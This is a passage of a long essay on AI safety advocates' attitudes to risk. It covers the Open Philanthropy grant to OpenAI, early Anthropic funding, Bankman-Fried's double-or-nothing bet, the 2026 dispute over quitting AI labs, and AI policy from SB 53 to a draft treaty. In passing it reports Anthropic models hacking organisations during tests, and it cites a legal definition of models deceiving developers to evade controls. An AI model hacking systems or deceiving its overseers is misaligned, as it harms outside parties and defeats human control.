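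Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over what happened than any group that only studied the risks. A board member could press for alignment research and planning for future policy problems. Open Philanthropy said that in this field it would generally invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact", which is almost exactly the attitude Toner describes.

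The funder also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who were its technical advisers, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2016 he had defended taking advice from friends, because he thought he would miss some of the best opportunities if he excluded the people whose judgement he most trusted. He may be right, but relying on their advice makes a bold decision hard to distinguish from a favour to friends, even for the person making it.

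The grant had critics from the start. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that if the money meant little to OpenAI, its main benefit from the grant was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI.

The grant could also have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. Suppose it had a 5% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, through Karnofsky's influence, and a 50% chance of raising that risk by a tenth of a point, by speeding OpenAI up. The expected benefit and the expected harm would both be 0.05 points, so the grant would do no good on balance. These probabilities are invented, and a slight change to either would make the grant look excellent or terrible.

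Outsiders can't easily tell what Karnofsky achieved as a director, because most board business is confidential. When he left in 2021, Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, replaced him. Two years later she and three other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days and she left the board. The seat therefore gave its holder real power, but not enough to make the decision last in the one well-known case.

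### Early money for Anthropic

By then Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million that May from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime donor to AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested.

The next round was much larger. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had led it. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time and planned to spend the money on infrastructure for large-scale experiments, reasoning that some safety problems appear only in large models. People in AI safety still disagree about whether that is a good reason to work at such a company.

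About $500 million of the second round came from FTX, and some or all of it appears to have belonged to FTX's customers. After the exchange failed, its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, a large profit on an investment the customers had never agreed to make.

### Did safety advocates speed AI up?

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, suggests in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that no one has accelerated AI more than the people who want to slow it down. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Tallinn also invested early. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence inspired OpenAI's founders, and a Future of Life Institute conference was the immediate prompt for starting the company.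 From 2015, effective altruists invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences.

Altman has agreed with part of this. He wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, which may have affected what Altman wrote, but Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI.

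It is harder to say how AI would have developed without safety advocates. Google and Nvidia are obvious answers to Landau-Taylor's question about who accelerated AI more, and neither needed safety advocates to see that AI could be profitable. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use.

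People who defend the OpenAI grant make a similar point. OpenAI already existed, with pledges of up to $1 billion from other backers, and would probably have gone to investors sooner if Open Philanthropy had refused. Critics answer that research is unpredictable, so paying for more attempts makes a breakthrough more likely. Suppose every experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. An extra $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. But a laboratory that already has $1 billion is almost certain to get one without the extra $30 million. OpenAI was somewhere between these extremes, since much of the pledged money never arrived.

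Advocates probably made the most difference in the early 2010s, when few investors took artificial general intelligence seriously and a few million dollars could keep a laboratory running. Their money mattered less once large companies had joined in, though by helping to start Anthropic they added another competitor. We can't estimate with much confidence how many months or years of difference any of this made.

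Speeding up AI shows a willingness to gamble only if the people who did it knew of the risk. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether raising the alarm might inspire people to build the dangerous technology. Both thought this entirely plausible, he says, and neither argued that the benefits would be greater. If he remembers the conversations correctly, these leaders knowingly took a very large risk without doing the expected-value calculation their movement is famous for.

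### A bet on doubling the world

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022).

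Bankman-Fried asked whether people would have settled the second Earth anyway, in which case it might add less value, and how anyone could be sure of the odds. Setting those doubts aside, he didn't refuse to play. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, invoking the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin game with an infinite expected prize that hardly anyone would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

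Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so by that measure another round is always worth playing. But the chance that anything survives n rounds is 0.51^n, which quickly approaches zero.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Worlds if it is | Expected number of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
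| 50 | 1 in 420 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion | 2.7 |

After 50 rounds, the expected number of worlds has nearly tripled, but this average comes entirely from a vast prize that almost nobody would win. Somebody who never stops will lose everything with probability one, so a plan to play forever is worth nothing, even to a risk-neutral person. She has to stop eventually, but she would prefer ten rounds to nine, eleven to ten, and so on, so expected value alone doesn't determine when.

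A gambler who plays for money has an easier problem because she can bet part of what she has. At these odds, her wealth grows fastest in the long run if she stakes 2% of it each time. In Cowen's game, the player has to stake the whole world on every round.

Bankman-Fried's answer is a poor guide to what AI safety advocates think about extinction. A person who would play Cowen's game should also be willing to build an AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone, if the alternative was no AI and success would make the future at least twice as good. Most of the community would be horrified by that bet. Its members can like risky grants and still refuse bets that risk extinction, because a funder can make another grant after one fails.

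### After FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw money that it no longer had. The staff of its charitable fund resigned. On 17 November 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, added a note to an interview that had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example, saying, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

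At Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as someone who would stake the survival of all life on a coin toss. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) puts the remark next to the exchange from Cowen's interview with Bankman-Fried. Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried had known his trading firm, Alameda, was spending customers' money on risky investments.

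Many effective altruists replied that their philosophy had never permitted theft. William MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away, condemned the fraud and said the movement should reject the idea that good ends justify such means. These replies are right, but they don't settle whether Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk would have been acceptable if he had gambled only with his own money.

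There are two good reasons to think it wouldn't have been. The first is that people overestimate their chances. If the true odds in Cowen's game were 49–51, each round would cut the expected number of worlds by 2%, so an error of two percentage points turns a good bet into a bad one. Someone who searches many gambles for the one with the highest expected value is also especially likely to choose one she has overrated.

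The other is that the failure of a big donor hurts everyone who relies on him. *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows that small donors may have reason to take risks on individual companies such as startups, because a small donor provides little of a cause's money and her losses barely affect it. A commenter disagreed even with that. Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's second-largest donor, and when he failed, many organisations lost money they had been counting on.

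Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky published an essay warning of the dangers of maximising. His old organisation, Coefficient Giving, is now more cautious in print than it was in 2016. It still regards saving 500 lives for certain and a 10% chance of saving 5,000 as equally promising. But it suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and says this can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. It also looks for projects "where the worst case is acceptable", a rule that would lead a funder to refuse Cowen's game at the first round.

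### Reckless, perhaps, but who?

The people behind these decisions gave large sums to projects they expected might fail, and put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that were building the technology they feared. A critic could more plausibly call them reckless than risk-averse. The OpenAI grant and the investments in Anthropic are the best evidence of recklessness, because people who had no part in those bets could suffer if they went wrong.

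But very few people made these decisions. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and in both of Anthropic's early rounds. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who also invested in the second round, were Bankman-Fried's colleagues. Bankman-Fried is an odd representative of AI safety, even among its funders. When Cowen asked him where he would give his next million dollars, he talked about preparing for pandemics and didn't mention AI.

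Other donors seem to be much more careful with what they give away. An adviser writes in *Most donors get risk wrong* that many donors hold wealth from AI "at enormous risk" but are often extremely risk-averse in their giving, though this is one adviser's impression. Most people in AI safety have never had millions of dollars to gamble with, and a researcher paid by one of these funders may have thought the OpenAI grant was a terrible idea.

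## Should people who fear AI help to build it?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of helping to train models there and at OpenAI. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him saying both companies were "gambling with our lives". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. Marks stayed because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

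Some early donors had funded AI companies with the same hope. By the autumn, people in AI safety were arguing openly about whether people who fear AI should help companies build it. This dispute is a good test of the safetyism charge because one side would accept building dangerous systems if that lowered the overall risk, while some on the other side thought building them was simply wrong.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

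In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises a view he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He defines it as holding that stopping is the only ethical course whatever anyone else does, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Under SURA, a company that understands the danger must stop building AI. Its employees must quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its rivals. A country that understands the danger must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China to carry on.

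Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, that researchers could use to work out how to align AI or to make humans more intelligent. In March he had written in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) that it was reasonable for protesters to ask each company to stop if all the others did, though he thought this very unlikely.

Plan C is Alexander's fallback in case governments never agree. Safety-minded companies stay ahead of the others until their AI is on the brink of superintelligence, and then pause together. They use these very advanced systems for alignment research during their lead, perhaps two months or six, and release the result just before their competitors catch up. This resembles the late pause Bostrom favours, except that the companies have to arrange it themselves while their rivals keep working. Alexander admits that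 the plan would be dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything much better if the race can't be stopped.

He says most people in AI safety prepared for something like Plan C until about 2023, because a global pause looked hopeless. ChatGPT then alarmed the public and made a pause more likely, and he agrees that the community was right to put more effort into pursuing one. But he thinks newer members either don't know that anyone ever took the fallback seriously or suspect that it is an accelerationist trick.

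### What the probabilities have to be

If the safety-minded companies stop, their example might make a global pause more likely. But if the pause never comes, less careful companies will build superintelligence. Alexander's argument therefore depends on how much stopping would raise the probability of a pause, and how much it would worsen everyone's chances without one.

This example uses invented numbers. It assumes a 10% chance of a global pause if the safety-minded companies keep building, and a 95% chance that humanity survives if there is a pause. The table shows how likely a pause would have to become for stopping to be the better choice, both for someone fairly hopeful about the fallback and for someone who thinks it nearly hopeless.

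| | Hopeful about the fallback | Nearly hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a pause, if safety-minded companies keep building | 70% | 10% |
| Survival without a pause, if they have stopped | 60% | 5% |
| Overall survival if they keep building | 72.5% | 18.5% |
| Chance of a pause needed to justify stopping | 36% | 15% |

The hopeful person needs the chance of a pause to more than triple, while the pessimist needs it to rise by only five points. Two people with the same values and the same method can therefore disagree about SURA because they disagree about Plan C.

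One employee's resignation changes these numbers only slightly, but she can still compare its two effects. If she is hopeful about surviving without a pause, resigning makes sense only if it raises the chance of a pause by at least 3.6 times as much as it lowers the chance of surviving without one. If she thinks survival without a pause is nearly hopeless, the increase need only be about as large as the decrease.

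The hopeful column is close to Alexander's own view. In an exchange that Zvi quotes, he puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and says a really good version of the fallback has a better than 90% chance of working. He reached the second figure by roughly halving his overall estimate of the danger, because a world with such a version would be much better than the one he expects. This is a reasonable way to keep his two guesses consistent, but it doesn't give other people a reason to accept the 90% figure.

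Alexander also suspects that some ways of abandoning the fallback would not help bring about a pause. If he is right, stopping in those ways is a mistake even for the pessimist in the table, because it only lowers her chance of survival without a pause, from 10% to 5%. Zvi disagrees. He expects moderate versions of SURA to make a pause more likely, and thinks they would probably improve the fallback too, since every company that races uses up time that everyone needs. If stopping slowed the race enough to make the fallback safer, it would be the better choice even with no effect on the chance of a global pause.

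### How much of a lead would there be?

The fallback needs a lead long enough to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company already intends something like this fallback. In CA23's account, Anthropic will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause for alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month.

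In the scenario Li Gan analysed, a month of safety research removes about 8% of the remaining danger. At that rate, a six-month lead would cut a 50% risk to about 30%, while a one-month lead would cut it only to 46%. Research on a nearly superintelligent system might go much faster, as Alexander hopes, but a month is still very little time to find a serious fault, fix it and check that the fix worked.

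Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that even a longer lead would be enough. In the same exchange, he calls it "extremely wild" to think that one group could solve alignment with an expected lead of six to twelve months. Zvi adds that the labs' current work suggests they would bungle a sound plan. He also says people might lose control of the future even if alignment succeeded, because nobody has a good plan for what to do with the resulting AIs. He isn't certain that the fallback would fail, but he respects people who are certain it would.

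CA23 also lists points in Anthropic's favor. The company's models behave better than OpenAI's, it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and its commercial success gives it influence over policy. That influence is one way a safety-minded company might make a global pause more likely by continuing to build.

All the arguments in this part of the dispute, including the case for quitting, are about consequences. None of them requires treating safety as sacred, and people could settle at least part of the dispute by finding out how far ahead the leading companies are.

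### Is building it wrong in itself?

Zvi also objects on moral grounds. He says that building something that might kill everyone is "deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule, whatever good might come of it. He isn't a deontologist, and he says the consequences can sometimes justify doing it anyway. But he wants people who do it to admit that it is wrong, and he thinks they need a very good reason.

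He accuses Alexander of relying on the old excuse that if one person refuses to do something evil, somebody else will do it. He is right that this is a poor excuse. A chemist who makes nerve gas for a dictator isn't innocent just because other chemists applied for the job. But Alexander makes a stronger claim, that safety-minded builders would make everyone less likely to die. If that were true, it would be a reason to build AI, but it needs much better evidence than the fact that other people are willing to build it.

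Alexander also compared working at an AI company to paying for its products, since customers help the company a little too. Zvi thinks the comparison is appalling, because the researcher is trying to create the dangerous system and a customer is not. Most moral traditions would agree that this difference in intent matters. Someone who counts only consequences would say the main difference is the researcher's much larger effect.

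Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different moral objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He bases it on a distinction from Alexander's own old essays, between weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, and weapons that work better for people who are in the right, such as logical argument. Vitalik thinks racing to build superintelligence is like violence in this respect, because it rewards whoever is fastest.

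He concludes that Plan C is in practice the same as the accelerationists' nationalism. Under both, the good people should race to build powerful AI before the bad people do. He thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has stopped trying to persuade a broad coalition and now trusts a small one.

The history of the AI companies gives this objection some force. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. If five companies each believe they are the most responsible, all five will race, and at most one of them can be right. Vitalik's rule against acting this way is a moral one, but he defends it partly by pointing to what happens when everybody breaks it. Someone who reasons by expected value can account for that by asking how her company's progress affects its rivals and by allowing for the chance that she has overrated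 her own side.

The claim that the two plans are practically the same is less convincing, because an accelerationist would never stop, whereas a company following Plan C would stop when its lead was most valuable. But until then, outsiders can't observe this difference and have only the company's word that it will stop.

Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin points out that the company dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. He also objects to its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had been expensive for Anthropic, including delaying its Mythos model, blocking a lot of biological research, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give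 up money for safety, but weaker evidence that it would give up the lead, since it was still among the leaders after making all of them.

### Ukraine, and the doomsday device

Alexander replied to Vitalik with a set of analogies, quoted in full in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He says he wants a mutual pause among governments, or failing that among companies, and accepts that the companies might not manage one. But he doesn't see why people who fail to get an agreement should then urge the better side to surrender.

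He thinks war is evil, for example, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He hates Twitter but still uses it, because otherwise bad people would dominate it. He admits that none of these comparisons is perfect.

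They all leave out the main feature of the dispute, which is that the better side might kill everyone by accident. Strengthening Ukraine's army doesn't make it more likely to exterminate humanity. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, but a country can keep them for decades without using them, while a company that builds a superintelligence may lose control of it without anyone deciding to attack.

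Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, offers analogies that include this danger. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises its own force to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

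His Mexican example also has a flaw, because it assumes a government strong enough to stop both the citizens and the cartels. Alexander agrees that such a government should stop both, since a global pause is his first choice. If the government had already collapsed, though, a villager might reasonably prefer the citizens to the cartels. Alexander's analogies all assume that nobody can stop the contest, so each writer has built part of his conclusion into his examples.

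Pace's doomsday device example is harder to answer, because it involves no government. The obvious defence of the company is that its device would be less likely to go off, and that having it would prevent the other one from going off. That defence again depends on the probabilities.

### Do resignations work?

One of Zvi's arguments for SURA is practical. He says people who quit major laboratories and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he credits Coxon with the tipping point after which many others felt able to say what they thought.

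The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that Amodei called for the industry to slow down days after two former Anthropic safety researchers aired their concerns, so they may have influenced him. But the July break-in at Hugging Face was also one of his reasons, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. Amodei may also have been planning his essay for some time.

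Coxon had called for a pause, and his post may not have had the effect he wanted. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) argues that the companies used it to present themselves as cautious leaders just before selling shares to the public. OpenAI answered that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both accounts can be true, since a company can improve its reputation by doing something useful.

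Coxon's case also shows the value of people who stay. His warning was harder to dismiss because Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, immediately confirmed it. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If they had all left years earlier, perhaps nobody inside the company would have been willing to say so.

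SURA, as Alexander defines it, does not distinguish between the two kinds of employee. Coxon worked on pretraining, when a model acquires most of its abilities, so his departure probably did little harm to safety research. It would hurt the fallback only by shortening Anthropic's lead. Marks's resignation would take an experienced safety researcher away from the most capable models. Someone who compares consequences could easily conclude that Coxon was right to leave and Marks is right to stay.

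David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned that autumn. According to Zvi, Robinson isn't very worried about extinction and left because he thought OpenAI handled even ordinary dangers carelessly. That reason doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence, so Alexander's probabilities are mostly irrelevant to it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, some of the best-known people in AI safety condemned the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good" in the "MisAnthropic Statement". According to Dossier, the signatories included Tegmark, Soares, the leaders of ControlAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety.

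That phrase combines two complaints. "Reckless" is about consequences, and Anthropic could rebut it by showing that its work reduces the danger. The complaint about power is moral, and would stand even if the risk were fairly low. A small group that decides for itself to gamble with everybody's lives may wrong the people it didn't ask, even if the gamble is a good one.

Dossier cites reports that Anthropic's founders have kept a permanent 50.1% of the votes. This supports the complaint about power, but it also makes Plan C more believable, because outside shareholders couldn't outvote founders who wanted to stop and use up the company's lead. The founders could also use their majority to refuse to stop.

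Anthropic was facing a related accusation at the time, that it planned to hand power over to AIs. In *AI #196*, Zvi calls this "handoverism" and reports that Amodei replied at length on Twitter. Zvi doubts that Anthropic has such a plan because he doubts that it has any plan.

### Which side is closer to safetyism?

Alexander is about as far from safetyism as anyone in the community. He would accept roughly a one in ten chance that superintelligence kills everyone, even if the fallback plan is carried out very well, because he thinks the likely alternatives are worse. Someone who treated safety as sacred could not accept that risk. The stronger criticism of his position, and of the early investments in AI companies, is that they are reckless.

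People who think building such an AI is always forbidden are closer to Lukianoff and Haidt's definition, because they refuse a trade that someone else considers favourable. They still don't meet the second half, which is about refusing however trivial the danger, since the dangers that worry Coxon and Hubinger are not trivial.

It is also unclear how many people hold the strict view. Zvi says that full SURA is rare and that even a weaker version is a minority position. He wants to "talk price" about how much time racing uses up and how much that time is worth, which suggests he sees racing as a trade-off. Habryka thinks people should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Vitalik claims only medium confidence in his own argument.

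In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) treat a similar disagreement as a question about where to spend money and effort. They exchanged statements until each had persuaded the other on many points.

Someone who did hold the strict view would differ from a safetyist in another way. Suppose she believed that working at Anthropic would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but refused because she thought it wrong to help build AI at all. She would be accepting about 80 million more expected deaths among people now alive in order to keep a moral rule. A safetyist puts safety before everything else, so he would have to take the job.

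## Do the policies restrict more than the reasoning calls for?

The rules that AI safety advocates ask for could affect everybody, not just the few people who work at AI companies or receive grants from safety funders. Toner thinks some of those rules deserve more criticism than the advocates' temperament does. She borrows the terms "dynamism" and "stasis" from *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), in which the American writer Virginia Postrel contrasts a world of constant discovery and competition with one planned and regulated for stability.

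### Dynamism and stasis

Postrel's contrast between stasists and dynamists cuts across left and right. In the trade disputes of the 1990s, free traders faced both conservatives worried about sovereignty and progressives worried about social justice. A stasist wants detailed rules that cover every case, and expects people with new ideas to justify them to a board first. A dynamist prefers a few general rules under which people can try many things and drop what fails. Someone who loves new technology can still be a stasist about how it should be introduced, so the contrast fits AI safety better than asking who likes technology.

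Toner thinks several of the field's habits favour stasis. For years, people in AI safety assumed that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper on AI races, concluded that a race is safer with fewer teams. A government could also supervise a few companies more easily than many. Other advocates favour nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities in few hands. Some ask each other for a "theory of victory", and the answer usually involves a single project building AGI. They tend to put off the question of what happens next.

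In 2023 many people in the field also wanted governments to license the training of the most powerful models. The paper that introduced the idea offered it as one option among several, but Toner says those focused on existential risk treated it as their standard recommendation for months. That August she helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, and the organisers concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least then.

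Toner doesn't think AI safety has to be stasist, only that some of its policies are. More people in the community now list concentrated power among the existential risks, and she gives some of the credit to Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project. BlueDot Impact, whose courses teach AI safety to newcomers, includes another version of her essay, *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, among its core readings. This suggests that it doesn't regard her criticism as an attack.

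Toner also warns the critics that advanced AI could itself end a dynamic world, by killing people, taking control from them, or helping a few to seize power and keep it. She counts human agency as part of dynamism, so an economy in which AIs invented and traded while people had no say wouldn't be dynamic in her sense. People who value trial and error therefore have their own reason to want these dangers prevented.

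Calling a rule stasist doesn't show that it's bad. The international ban on biological weapons is uniform and leaves no room for experiment, yet few people would want it looser. Postrel's contrast helps identify what is lost under a rule, but someone still has to judge whether the rule's benefits justify that loss.

### A camera around every neck

Toner's least favourite paper on existential risk is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Bostrom proposes that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and at settling disputes between countries. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts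 over a decade.

His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people. Punishing them afterwards would be no use, so governments would have to catch nearly all of them beforehand.

Bostrom describes what that might take. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", fitted with cameras and microphones, around the neck. Software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He thinks the system could cost $140 per person a year, or about $1.1 trillion worldwide.

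Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends this. One participant in a dispute over the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* insists that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom's paper mostly supports that reading. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He suggests milder measures, such as background checks for workers in some laboratories, though he thinks they would cover only some of the dangers. He notes that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion and that a world government, once captured, might never let anyone try an alternative, but he doesn't weigh these risks against the benefits.

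Toner objects that people who think this way focus on worlds that contain such an invention, and seem not to care how bad their solutions would be in worlds that don't. She also suspects that many inventions are dangerous only in circumstances that societies could change. Similarly, the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable and warned of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

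### What California's law requires

The laws that safety advocates have won are much less restrictive than this. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice, and the legislature based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

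Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that trains one and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. Companies of either size must report a serious incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

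The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, and models don't need official approval. A company can train and sell any model it likes if it publishes the required documents and follows its own plan. It can even weaken the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

There is little direct evidence of compliance costs. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, and AGORA's text shows that a company can meet the reporting duty with the technical document it releases with a model anyway, so the extra expense is probably small for the largest companies. The maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan.

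The bill's supporters gave up a lot to get it passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The three organisations sponsoring the bill, including the youth group Encode Justice, kept supporting it, but some business groups still opposed it.

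Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could hardly call this law excessive, and might well think it too weak. It isn't clear that the law would even have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and most of the law's definitions of a serious incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and the state could disagree about whether the break-in met that definition.

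Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to disclose similar information to regulators. Publication suits Postrel's approach better, because rivals, journalists and researchers can check a company's claims. Toner also counts transparency, whistleblower protections and outside audits among the policies a dynamist can support. But incident reports and assessments of models that companies use only internally stay confidential in California, and the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary.

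### From disclosure to a treaty

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Licensing would go much further by requiring a company to get permission before it could proceed. MIRI's draft treaty would go further still and forbid large training runs.

| | Trigger | What it demands | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
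| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Public reports and notice of serious incidents | Smaller models and everyone who uses AI |
| Licensing, as proposed in 2023 | A threshold that the government would choose | A regulator's permission | Models below the threshold |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 operations | No training above the limit | Use of existing models, and small training runs |

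The treaty's limit is a hundredth of the size at which California starts asking for reports. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, or twenty times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and spreading those through the economy might bring very large benefits. But nobody could lawfully repeat GPT-4's training run, and anyone with more than about 16 advanced AI chips would have to let inspectors monitor them.

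Limits on computing power also tend to grow stricter. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after seven years a developer could match a model that needs 10^26 operations today while staying under the treaty's limit. The draft treaty therefore restricts research that would make powerful AI easier to build, as well as the few enormous data centres that could train it now. Restricting research, like Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war, is hard to defend without near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone.

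Keep The Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes restricting AI systems based on what they can do. Aguirre would forbid systems that combine great intelligence, generality and autonomy, but allow narrow tools, programs that only answer questions, and general systems that don't surpass people. He writes that "this leaves a lot of powerful AI". Regulators might have trouble enforcing the distinction, though, because an engineer can often turn a program that answers questions into an autonomous agent by connecting it to other software.

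### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, the critic of the race to build superintelligence, wants to reduce the danger without putting anyone in charge. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and for choosing ones that don't depend on a central authority. The "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential", the last because he wants to accelerate some technologies more than others.

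He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Within a day or so of the new virus being sequenced, pocket testers can detect it in a single breath. Most buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical facility will soon be able to make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. That is enough to end the outbreak in two months, and no government has to order a lockdown.

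Buterin thinks central control is often itself a source of danger, and cites the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He is just as critical of people who want to slow technology in general, because he thinks delay does enormous harm and whoever cheats will get ahead. His position is close to what Toner wants, and she lists defensive technology among her "good bets".

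AI safety advocates raised the objection he found most compelling. They told him his plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that nobody could refit the world's buildings and computers in time, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology down.

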